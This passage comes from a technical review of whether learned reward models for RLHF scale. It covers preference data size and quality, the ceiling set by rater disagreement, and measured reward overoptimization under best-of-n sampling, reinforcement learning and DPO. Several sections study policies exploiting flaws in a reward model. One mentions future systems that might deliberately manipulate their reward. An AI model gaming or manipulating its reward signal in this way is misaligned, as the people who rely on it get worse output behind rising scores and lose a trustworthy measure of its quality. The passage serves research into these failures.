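The team's main explanation is style. Early in training, the model was right 82 percent of the time when forum users had preferred the longer answer, but only 57 percent when they had preferred the shorter one. As training continued, accuracy rose in the shorter-answer cases and held steady in the others, so the scores came to depend less on length. Arena voters and GPT-4 are sensitive to length and formatting, so a reward model that stops favouring long answers will disagree with them more often. After a statistical correction for both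 features, the largest model outperformed the 7-billion-parameter one, except on GPT-4's judgements. More training data still brought no improvement, which Wang and colleagues leave as an open question.

Another possible reason is that StackExchange voters mostly upvote answers that solve a technical problem, so even 15 million of their votes may contain little information about taste. In later experiments that allow a rough check of this, the team trained 72-billion-parameter reward models on three existing sets of preference data, without the forum votes, and corrected the scores for style. The accuracies below show how often each model picked the arena voters' choice and the correct solution to a mathematics problem.

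| Comparisons in the training set | Arena votes | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| about 7,000 | 64.8% | 69.9% |
| about 100,000 | 65.1% | 72.8% |
| about 800,000 | 68.1% | 79.4% |

The three datasets differ in quality as well as size, so comparing them doesn't give a proper scaling curve. Using the largest set instead of the smallest added 9.4 points in mathematics but only 3.4 on arena votes. Training on the forum votes first added 3.7 to 7.2 points in mathematics and 0.8 to 1.9 on arena votes. Reward models seem to get better at predicting taste as data grows, but slowly.

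### More data or better data

The source of the comparisons can matter as much as their number. Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. It predicted arena votes with 62.8 percent accuracy when trained on StackExchange, 60.2 percent on Quora and 55.1 percent on Reddit. Training on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave 62.9 percent, about the same as training on pairs from the whole site.

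*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) examined four preference datasets with 30,000 to 200,000 examples. For most datasets, adding more examples did not improve performance on most tasks, and sometimes lowered scores on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for reward models. Buying more comparisons of the same kind may therefore do little to improve a reward model.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a dataset built for both quantity and quality, with 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of them curated. People checked pairs for quality, and language models under human guidance extended their judgements to the rest. The resulting reward models had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model outperformed the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model on average across seven benchmarks. The curated mixture also produced better reward models than any existing collection of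 preference data.

A reward model can therefore outperform one about 40 times larger if its data is good enough. But curation does not always improve a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out low-confidence labels made theirs less accurate, and that removing the labelers who agreed least with others did not help. They had trained their labelers closely and dismissed the poorest performers, so they probably had fewer bad labels to remove than a team collecting tens of millions of pairs.

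*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes POLAR, a method that aims to do most of a reward model's training without human judgements. The reward model is given three responses to one prompt, two from the same language model and one from another, and learns to give a higher score to the pair from the same model. Any collection of language models can supply such examples, so the amount of data is limited mainly by computation. In a second stage, people rank three responses to each prompt, and the reward model learns human standards from these rankings. Once trained, it scores a response by comparing it with a reference answer that represents the desired behaviour.

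POLAR is the most direct application of the bitter lesson to reward models so far. Dou and colleagues report that performance followed a power law in compute, with a correlation close to 0.99. Compared with the strongest earlier reward models they tested, their 7-billion-parameter model raised accuracy from 54.8 to 81.0 percent in science and technical subjects and from 57.9 to 85.5 percent in creative writing. It also beat the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM by an average of 5.8 points.

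The creative-writing result is weaker evidence that taste improves with scale than it seems, because someone has to supply POLAR with a reference answer that already shows what good writing looks like for that prompt. An ordinary reward model has to work this out from the prompt. The result is therefore better evidence that POLAR can recognize similarity to a good example than that it can identify which example people would want.

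### The ceiling set by disagreement

No reward model can predict raters perfectly, because raters disagree with one another. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers chose the same summary 72 percent of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. InstructGPT's contractors agreed at a similar rate. Bai and colleagues agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63 percent of comparisons. Their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

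An agreement rate of 72 percent does not mean that a reward model can be right at most 72 percent of the time. *TripScore* (2025), a study of automated travel planning, shows how to estimate the limit. Suppose that every comparison has one right answer and that each rater independently finds it with probability r. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so with two options

agreement = r² + (1 − r)².

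An agreement rate of 0.72 gives r = 0.83, so a reward model that always picked the right answer would match a single rater's choice 83 percent of the time.

This is the most favourable case. Suppose instead that raters are unanimous on 44 percent of the pairs and choose at random on the other 56 percent. They will still agree 72 percent of the time (44 + 28), but no model can predict more than 72 percent of their choices. So 72 percent agreement is compatible with an accuracy ceiling anywhere between 72 and 83 percent. If an accuracy curve levels off in this range, either the reward model has stopped learning or there may be nothing left to learn from single choices.

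Better instructions can increase agreement between annotators. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark that includes images, three annotators judged each example. The share of comparisons on which they did not disagree rose from 63 to 75 percent after the team improved the instructions. Discussion can have a larger effect. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other on about 65 percent of the hardest comparisons and 80 percent of the easiest, but on about 95 percent of those they had discussed.

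Raters change many of their first choices after discussing them. If a reward model picks the summary that a rater would have chosen after discussion, an accuracy test based on first choices may count this as an error. The test can also give credit for repeating raters' mistakes. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work, so a reward model that learned this preference would score higher on the test. Agreement with raters shows how well a model predicts their choices under the test's conditions. To find out whether the model matches what people would want on reflection, researchers would need a separate record of considered judgements. Discussion is an imperfect way to obtain those judgements, since colleagues sometimes agree because one of them gives way.

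### From accuracy to a better policy

Developers care about accuracy because they expect a more accurate reward model to train a better policy. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher accuracy on the first version of RewardBench tended to produce worse policies.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, built from new human-written prompts. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it, and its scores correlate highly with performance in later use. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), it has 1,865 cases, and in all but one of its six subsets the reward model has to pick one good response out of four. This format may account for part of the drop. If a model ranks the good response above any single bad one 90 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will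 rank the good response above all three bad ones only 73 percent of the time. The subsets cover factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instructions, safety and ties, so a high score is little evidence of taste.

A more accurate reward model can produce a lower-rated policy, even within one family of models. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to pick the better of two stories. Some gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes labelled the training pairs and later rated the policies trained with these judges. The reasoning judges predicted its labels more accurately at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating.

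The same thing happened during the training of a single reasoning judge. Its accuracy rose from 79.2 percent after 250 steps to 82.3 percent after 300, but the earlier version trained the better policy. Judge size predicted policy quality more reliably. Across the experiments with verdict-only judges, each doubling of the judge's size went with a gain of about 136 Elo points for the policy, enough to win about 69 percent of comparisons against the policy trained with a judge half the size.

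Raychev and colleagues are cautious about this result. The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned, and the model that rated the policies was itself a verdict-only judge from the same family. Another model compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred those from the policies trained by verdict-only judges in 42, which is inconclusive. No people rated the stories. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), a study of scalar reward models, also takes its labels from a larger model. Such experiments can measure how well a small reward model copies a large one, but not how well it predicts people's preferences.

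*Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) varies model sizes, data and algorithms across the whole procedure and concludes that RLHF scales less effectively than pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Larger policies gained less from RLHF, and extra data and computation soon helped little. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising the share of newly collected training data from 10 percent to 20 or 50 percent made the policy noticeably worse, which the paper attributes to a shortage of good prompts. A reward model can therefore keep improving while the policy trained on it barely improves.

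Wang and colleagues had better results training a policy with a reward model that had first learned from the 15 million forum votes. The policy's score rose from 56.6 to 64.5 on their internal programming test and from 73.5 to 78.1 on creative writing. The writing result is the best sign that scale can help with taste, though the team used its own tests and followed a method that has an AI model as the judge.

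### Correctness, taste and contested values

Tests against human votes suggest a similar difference between subjects. *DualEval* (2026) compared the judgments of two reward models, one proprietary and one public, with people's choices. Both were most accurate in mathematics, at 87.5 and 70.8 percent, compared with 74.2 and 59.6 percent on general prompts. They were no more accurate on programming than on general prompts, perhaps because people who compare programs also care about explanation and layout. The samples were small, with only 120 pairs in mathematics.

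*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports the correlation between models' and people's scores for responses, where 1 means identical rankings. Size made almost no difference among ordinary language models from the Llama family, with a correlation of 0.42 at 1 billion parameters and 0.43 at 70 billion. For a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the correlation was 0.25 over all 500 examples and 0.11 on the 65 percent where people disagreed most. Some drop is expected because an average of conflicting ratings is a less stable target. But these are also the cases where learning from judgements is most needed, because nobody can settle them with an answer key.

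There is therefore good evidence that learned objectives improve with scale at judging correctness and at resisting polished but flawed responses, at least when the reward model is large. For taste, the measured gains are small, depend heavily on whose choices supply the data, or come from tests judged by AI models. Wang and colleagues conclude that progress on subjective questions depends more on better ways of collecting and modelling preferences than on additional pretraining data.

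There is even less evidence on contested values, because accuracy is the wrong measure. If 55 percent of people prefer one answer to a moral question and 45 percent prefer the other, even a perfect reward model will predict individual choices correctly only 55 percent of the time. More data could still improve a model's estimate of how opinion divides. Bai and colleagues found that the probabilities from their helpfulness models were well calibrated, meaning that they matched how often crowdworkers chose each response. But a precise estimate of the split does not determine which answer a system should give, or whether the raters were the right people to ask.

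## What happens when a learned reward is optimized hard?

When developers optimize a learned reward, the outputs usually improve at first and then get worse, even though the reward keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimization and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Learning values from judgements could still work despite the decline, depending on how soon the decline begins and whether larger reward models and more data delay it enough.

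### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They had to measure the quality of a policy's outputs at many levels of optimization. Human labels would have cost too much, because the differences are small and each level needs many judgements. They therefore used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead of people and treated its score as the true quality, or gold reward.

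The experiment then followed the usual procedure with this model as the rater. A policy generated pairs of responses, and the gold model marked the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 such comparisons, set aside 10 percent for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The score from one of these smaller models is the proxy reward. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy for the proxy reward, either by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold reward, measured in standard deviations from the starting policy's average score.

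One of the test prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among the first 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy gave the highest score to the usual solution, "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. Among 100 answers, the highest-scoring one was about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Among 30,000, the highest-scoring answer was about a pothole, and its gold reward was 0.55. The gold reward for a single prompt can thus rise and fall several times as the number of answers grows, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

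Most people would presumably prefer the sponge to the pothole. If so, the gold model made a mistake, and the experiment treated its preference as correct. The experiment measures only how well a proxy copies the gold model, so it cannot detect the gold model's own errors. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another. A small GPT-3 model may share more errors with a larger one than with people, which would make the proxies look more reliable than they are.

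### Two formulas for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting policy. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change. If a policy starts with two equally likely answers, shifting them to 60 and 40 percent takes 0.02 nats, and shifting them twice as far, to 70 and 30 percent, takes 0.08. The square root therefore behaves more like an ordinary distance. In terms of d, the gold reward R is

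R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

In both formulas, α reflects how much the policy gains from optimization, and β reflects how strongly those gains shrink as optimization continues. Their values differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different shapes, not by deriving them from theory. The one for reinforcement learning is infinitely steep at d = 0, so it probably does not hold at the very start of training. They tested the best-of-n formula more rigorously, choosing it after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples and then finding that it correctly predicted the gold reward for up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats.

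The best-of-n formula expands to αd − βd², and its slope, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/2β. The reward peaks there at α²/4β. At twice that distance, d = α/β, the reward has fallen back to its starting value.

Suppose, for illustration, that α = 1 and β = 0.2. The peak comes at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. A better reward model with β = 0.1 would double the peak reward from 1.25 to 2.5 but move the peak to 25 nats, which takes about 2 × 10¹¹ samples.

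| Samples | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward, β = 0.2 | Gold reward, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 1.88 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 | 2.16 |
| 2 × 10¹¹ | 25 | 0 | 2.50 |

Best-of-n sampling over-optimizes a reward model fairly slowly because its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples. With the worse reward model, 16 samples provide most of the gain, and at 60,000 samples the reward is still only 7 percent below its peak. At 200 billion samples, the better reward model reaches its peak and the worse one has lost all its gains, but nobody draws that many answers to a prompt.

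Nothing similar slows reinforcement learning. Its formula peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero where log d = α/β, which is about 2.7 times as far from the start. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If both patterns hold over the whole range, a run about 2.7 times as long as the best one will lose its entire gain, and a developer could easily train for that long.

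A better reward model also allows less extra optimization here than in the best-of-n example. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 20, which allows about seven times as many training steps. In the best-of-n example, halving β allowed more than 100 million times as many samples. These numbers are again only illustrative, but they show that "keeping pace" means something different for each method.

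KL divergence is also a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, because reinforcement learning needs much more of it both to improve the outputs and to make them worse. Gao and colleagues found that the methods look more alike at equal proxy reward. At first, reinforcement learning produces less gold reward for a given proxy reward, but its gold reward eventually reaches a higher peak.

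### What changed with scale

The experiment is good evidence that larger reward models are more resistant to optimization, at least across the thousandfold range of proxy sizes tested. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the size of the proxy, while β fell steadily. In best-of-n sampling, both changed smoothly. The trends were roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in size lowered β by about the same amount. Such a trend cannot continue forever, because β would eventually become negative, and further optimization would then always help.

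More data helped too, but reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that threshold they all improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger models did not need much less data to start improving, though Gao and colleagues say this contradicts some of their other internal findings.

They also checked whether the reward models simply needed more training. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686, and four passes over the same comparisons lowered it to 0.684, with no change in the gold reward. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons took as many steps as the four passes, but it lowered the loss to 0.655 and gave much better results. In this test, more computation could not make up for having too few judgements. *The data law*, which later researchers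 proposed, concerns how far more judgements can prevent the decline.

Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, whether they reached that loss through size or data. They found only weak evidence for this. Even if it holds among reward models of one type with the same rater, it may not hold across models trained in different ways, as the comparison of reasoning and verdict-only judges suggests.

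A larger policy overoptimized about as much as a smaller one. The researchers optimized policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger policy started with better outputs and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was also almost the same. This surprised the researchers, who had thought a larger policy might exploit the reward model faster. The result is encouraging if policies keep growing, but a comparison of two sizes is thin evidence for a trend.

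Gao and colleagues did not expect their policies to be powerful enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They think future systems might be powerful enough to do so, and that their formulas could then no longer hold.

The KL penalty, the usual safeguard against moving too far, made the gold reward level off earlier, much as stopping training early would have. At a given distance, a policy trained with the penalty had a higher proxy reward than one trained without it, but its gold reward was not measurably higher. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings.

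If the penalty acts like early stopping, someone still has to decide when to stop. They can't tell from the proxy reward, because it keeps rising after the gold reward has peaked. Developers could estimate α and β from gold rewards, but outside a synthetic experiment this means asking people to judge the policy's new outputs.

### The same curve with human raters

Stiennon and colleagues had already found this pattern in 2020, using human judgments as the standard. They trained several policies to summarize Reddit posts, all with an earlier version of their reward model but each with a different KL penalty. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with those written by the original posters.

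Under light optimization, the labelers liked the summaries better. As optimization increased, they preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted. Eventually the predictions and preferences were anti-correlated, so summaries with higher scores tended to be ones people liked less. One of the policies had reached a KL divergence of 250 nats from its starting point, whereas choosing the best of 2,048 samples produces a divergence of at most 6.6 nats.

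This experiment answers the main objection to a synthetic standard, since people, rather than another reward model, judged the summaries to be getting worse. It cannot show how the peak moves with the reward model's size or the amount of data, which Gao and colleagues set out to measure. It also covers only one task, with summaries of no more than 48 tokens. The curve is for a reward model that the team later replaced. The replacement's training data included thousands of comparisons between outputs of policies optimized against the old model, so it may have withstood more optimization.

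The learned reward still did better than a hand-written measure. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n sampling to optimize three of their reward models and ROUGE, a standard score for the overlap between a summary and a human-written reference. Labelers' preference for the selected summaries peaked earlier with ROUGE than with the reward models, and at a substantially lower level. ROUGE also became less informative as the policies improved. It agreed with labelers on about 57 percent of comparisons between summaries from models trained only by imitation. When the summaries came from a policy trained on human feedback, agreement fell to about 50 percent, which is chance, while the reward models agreed with labelers on 62 percent.

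These results support part of the reply. Learning the objective did not prevent overoptimization, but it let developers optimize further before quality declined than a simple formula would have. Labelers also judged summaries from best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning to be of similar quality at the same average proxy reward, although reinforcement learning had moved the policy further from its starting point. This fits Gao and colleagues' comparison of the two methods.

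### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) might avoid overoptimization, because it trains the policy on a fixed set of comparisons and never searches for outputs that a separate reward model overrates. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 of OpenAI's summary comparisons, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. The three methods apply different loss functions to the same differences in probability. For each method they tried seven values of β, here the coefficient that controls how far the policy moves. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

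All three methods produced the familiar pattern in which policies won more comparisons and then fewer as they moved further from their starting points. With weak constraints, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse.

The decline can still happen with fixed comparisons because they don't cover most possible responses. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three responses to one prompt, A, B and C. The data contains one vote for A over B and one for B over A. A policy that gives A and B half the time each fits these votes perfectly, but so does a policy that almost always gives C, which nobody has compared with anything. In a larger toy problem, training moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data.

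Model size had a clearer effect here than in Gao and colleagues' comparison of policies. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its starting point and began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization and, under IPO, showed little or no decline. The two findings are compatible because Gao and colleagues enlarged only the policy. In DPO and its relatives, one network is both the policy and the implicit reward model, so enlarging it also improves the reward.

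The smaller models also relied more on length. But a version of DPO that corrects for length still overoptimized, and may have done so more than standard DPO. Among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implicit reward had no discernible relationship with how often the policy won, so it didn't help in choosing a model.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. However, a quadratic curve in d, which is the shape of their best-of-n formula, fit about as well. The experiment therefore confirms that win rates rise and then fall, but it cannot show which formula is right.

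GPT-4's verdicts are also an uncertain substitute for human judgement. GPT-4 judged only 256 posts per model, so each win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and a small dip in a single curve could be chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the same pattern across methods and settings. The pattern also appeared with a different model, Gemma2-2b, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The researchers did not have the resources to test larger models.

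### Results from newer models

The most recent evidence comes from Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiments on Qwen3 models. They used an online form of DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories for the judge to compare. A gold model, which matched Reddit votes on 79 percent of held-out pairs, rated a snapshot of the policy every 10 steps for about 460 steps.

The policies trained with reasoning judges ended an average of 130 Elo points below their peaks, compared with 60 points for those trained with verdict-only judges. These gaps mean the peak version would win about 68 and 59 percent of comparisons with the final one, respectively. Some of the loss is probably measurement error, because the highest of 47 imprecise snapshot scores will usually be an overestimate.

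In one pair of runs, the decline was large enough to reverse the ranking. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a specially trained reasoning judge peaked at 803 points and then fell to 501, while the same policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of the judge finished at 542. Training the judge therefore helped only if the developer stopped training the policy before its score fell too far.

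Raychev and colleagues found a different effect of policy size than Gao and colleagues did. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy at around step 130. The largest policy reached the highest peak but declined soonest. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses faster, though their data cannot establish this.

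The disagreement may arise partly because the studies measured optimization differently. Gao and colleagues located the peak by KL divergence, and Raychev and colleagues by training steps. But Gao and colleagues' larger policy had moved less after the same number of steps, which makes the disagreement harder to explain this way. The studies also used different training methods and different kinds of reward model. With verdict-only judges, the larger Qwen3 policies did better, and the 8-billion-parameter one peaked at step 450, almost at the end of the run. It remains unclear whether stronger policies need stronger judges to avoid an early decline, and the answer matters a great deal for the premise about keeping pace.

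In another set of runs with a verdict-only judge, looser constraints did no visible harm. When Raychev and colleagues reduced β in DPO from 0.1 to 0.002, the policy's peak gold rating rose from under 400 to more than 1,100 points. Those runs may have ended before any decline began. A high rating can also hide problems. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories the policy wrote at its peak rating began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time cannot detect repetition across thousands of stories, but a person who read several would quickly notice it.

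The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls eventual decline a "structural guarantee" when developers optimize a simplified version of what people want. That claim goes further than these experiments, in which the largest IPO model and some of the Qwen3 policies showed little or no decline in the range tested. The survey also cites a theoretical result by Khalaf and colleagues that an initial improvement followed by decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods similar to best-of-n sampling. A developer would still need to know whether the decline begins after 1,400 samples or 200 billion.

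## Why do small errors in a reward model grow, and can more data prevent it?

An output can get a high score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Optimization selects high-scoring outputs in both cases, so it finds overrated ones far more often than random sampling would. A reward model that is accurate on average may therefore be badly wrong about the outputs a policy ends up producing. More preference data corrects some of these errors but not all, and each further gain takes far more data than the last.

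### Random error

Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent random error, and that the true reward and the error are normally distributed with the same spread. An output that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, only 2 points above average in true reward. In units of the true reward's standard deviation, the highest-scoring of 16 outputs has an average proxy score of 2.5 and an average true reward of 1.25. These averages rise to 4.6 and 2.3 for the best of 1,000, and to 6.9 and 3.4 for the best of a million. The gap between them widens, but the true reward keeps rising, so this kind of error cannot produce the peak that Gao and colleagues measured.

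Training with a KL penalty gives the same result. The best policy weights each output's starting probability by e^(proxy/β). Since the proxy is the true reward plus the error, this factor splits into e^(true reward/β) and e^(error/β). If the error is independent of the true reward, the second factor doesn't affect how good the outputs are and only moves the policy further than necessary. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) states a general version of this result, which applies when the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast. If the true reward also has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the policy's expected true reward without limit.

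Requiring a reward model's error to be independent of the true reward is stricter than requiring it to average zero. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a reward model scores an output without error if its true reward is more than one standard deviation from the average, in either direction. The model adds random error with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of the mediocre outputs in between. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre outputs can score above their true reward, so they make up most of the highest scorers. The outputs that score above 1 have an average true reward of 0.74, and those that score above 3 have an average of only 0.34. Kwa and colleagues state that this average returns to zero as the cutoff rises. By direct calculation, it eventually rises again and approaches 1 but never exceeds it, whereas with independent error it would keep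 growing.

They suspect that a link between error and quality also explains the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiment. A policy trained to get high scores may find features that raise the reward model's score but lower the gold model's.

### Errors on unfamiliar outputs

A standard inequality limits the damage when a policy moves away from the outputs its reward model learned from:

average error on the policy's outputs ≤ √(C × average squared error on the training outputs).

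Here C is the average, over the training data, of the square of a ratio: how often the policy produces an output divided by how often that output appears in the data. C equals 1 if the two frequencies match for every output, and it grows quickly as the policy produces more outputs that were rare in the data.

Suppose a reward model is exactly right except about one kind of output, which it overrates by 10 points. If that kind makes up one in 10,000 training examples, the model's average squared error on them is 100/10,000, or 0.01. If the policy learns to produce that kind of output half the time, C rises to about 2,500, and the inequality limits the average error to about √(2,500 × 0.01), or 5 points, which is also the actual average. If the starting policy resembled the training data, this change takes only 3.9 nats of KL divergence, less than choosing the best of 1,000 samples takes.

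*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a bound from the same two assumptions: the training error is bounded, and every output the policy can produce had some chance of appearing in the training data. More comparisons lower the training error, so they help as long as the policy stays close to the data. If the policy moves away, C can grow much faster than the error shrinks.

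Even unlimited comparisons might not be enough if they all come from the starting policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives this for a reward model that cannot match human judgement exactly, whatever its parameters. With enough data, such a model learns the best approximation for the starting policy's outputs, which is generally not the best one for a later policy's. A larger network should help because it can come closer to human judgement. The usual remedy, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes.

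A single rare output can cause the whole rise and fall in true value. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model has three possible outputs. Two each appear 49 percent of the time and have true values of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2 percent of the time and has a true value of 0.4, but a spurious feature gives it the highest score. The reward still looks useful over ordinary outputs because it ranks the two common ones correctly and the third is rare. The table applies best-of-n sampling to these numbers.

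| Outputs sampled | Chance of choosing the worst output | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.76 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.73 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

Optimizing a flawed proxy does not always improve the true reward at first. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two such proxies in a small artificial problem where the average true reward starts at 0.31. Selecting by one proxy raised the true reward to about 0.68 before it fell toward 0.10, while selecting by the other lowered it from the start.

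In these examples, which outputs the reward model gets wrong matters more than the size of its average error. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) identifies two harmful cases. If a bad output scores higher than the truly best one, full optimization can lead the policy to it. If a bad output scores below the best one but above the policy's current average, the policy won't end there, but training may stall around it for a while.

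### Rare but enormous errors

Kwa and colleagues prove that the KL penalty can fail completely as a safeguard if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Financial returns are a familiar example.

Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³, so that one in a billion of the original policy's outputs has an error above 1,000. A new policy that produces such outputs 1 percent of the time gains at least 10 points of average proxy reward, with a KL divergence from the original policy of only 0.15 nats. If it instead produced outputs with errors above one million once in every 100,000 outputs, it would gain the same 10 points with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by 10 points would require a divergence of at least 50 nats.

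Almost all of this policy's outputs are the same as before, so its true reward hardly changes. The theorem shows that for any heavy-tailed proxy reward, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy ends up no better than the starting one. The proof doesn't require the error to be independent of quality. More data wouldn't help if it only made every error smaller by the same factor, because the distribution would still be heavy-tailed.

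The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues think the policy is more likely to keep moving under an ordinary penalty, and the true reward may rise as well. They are more pessimistic about a fixed cap on KL divergence, since training would then favor policies that use all the allowed divergence to exploit rare, extreme errors. Developers could rule out these errors by limiting the maximum score. But for a task such as stock trading, where rare gains and losses matter a great deal, a capped reward would misstate the goal.

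Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. Random strings of tokens gave an ambiguous result for the larger reward model. The team then searched for strings with extreme scores, using a method designed to attack language models. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that a policy producing it 1 percent of the time would diverge from the original policy by 13 nats to gain about 0.02 points. These two reward models therefore seem safe from this failure, although nobody can search all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

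### Features that the reward leaves out

A proxy can also be accurate about everything it measures and still omit something that people care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a world with several valuable attributes and limited resources, where increasing one attribute eventually requires reducing another. The proxy covers only some of the attributes. They prove that if optimization settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the agent could lower it and spend the freed resources on something the proxy rewards.

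Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, because the other two are harder to measure. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each and the others at 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8. As the system shifts resources toward the two it is rewarded for, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement reach 7.1 and the others reach zero.

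The loss stops there because pushing diversity below zero frees no more resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can grow without limit if the missing attributes can fall far enough and if pushing the world far in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable. The second condition holds, for example, when each additional unit of an attribute adds less value relative to the resources it uses. The result does not depend on the choice of optimization algorithm.

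A learned reward could avoid this problem if the comparisons revealed every attribute, since nobody has to list the attributes in advance. But a rater who compares two recommended articles cannot see how a year of such recommendations affects a community. If neither the articles nor the raters' choices contain that information, more comparisons of the same kind won't supply it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two theoretical solutions. If the agent can hold the missing attributes constant, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. Alternatively, people can keep revising the proxy so that it always includes the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require. This works if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. In the worst case, where the agent may destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, the best policy is to switch it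 off immediately.

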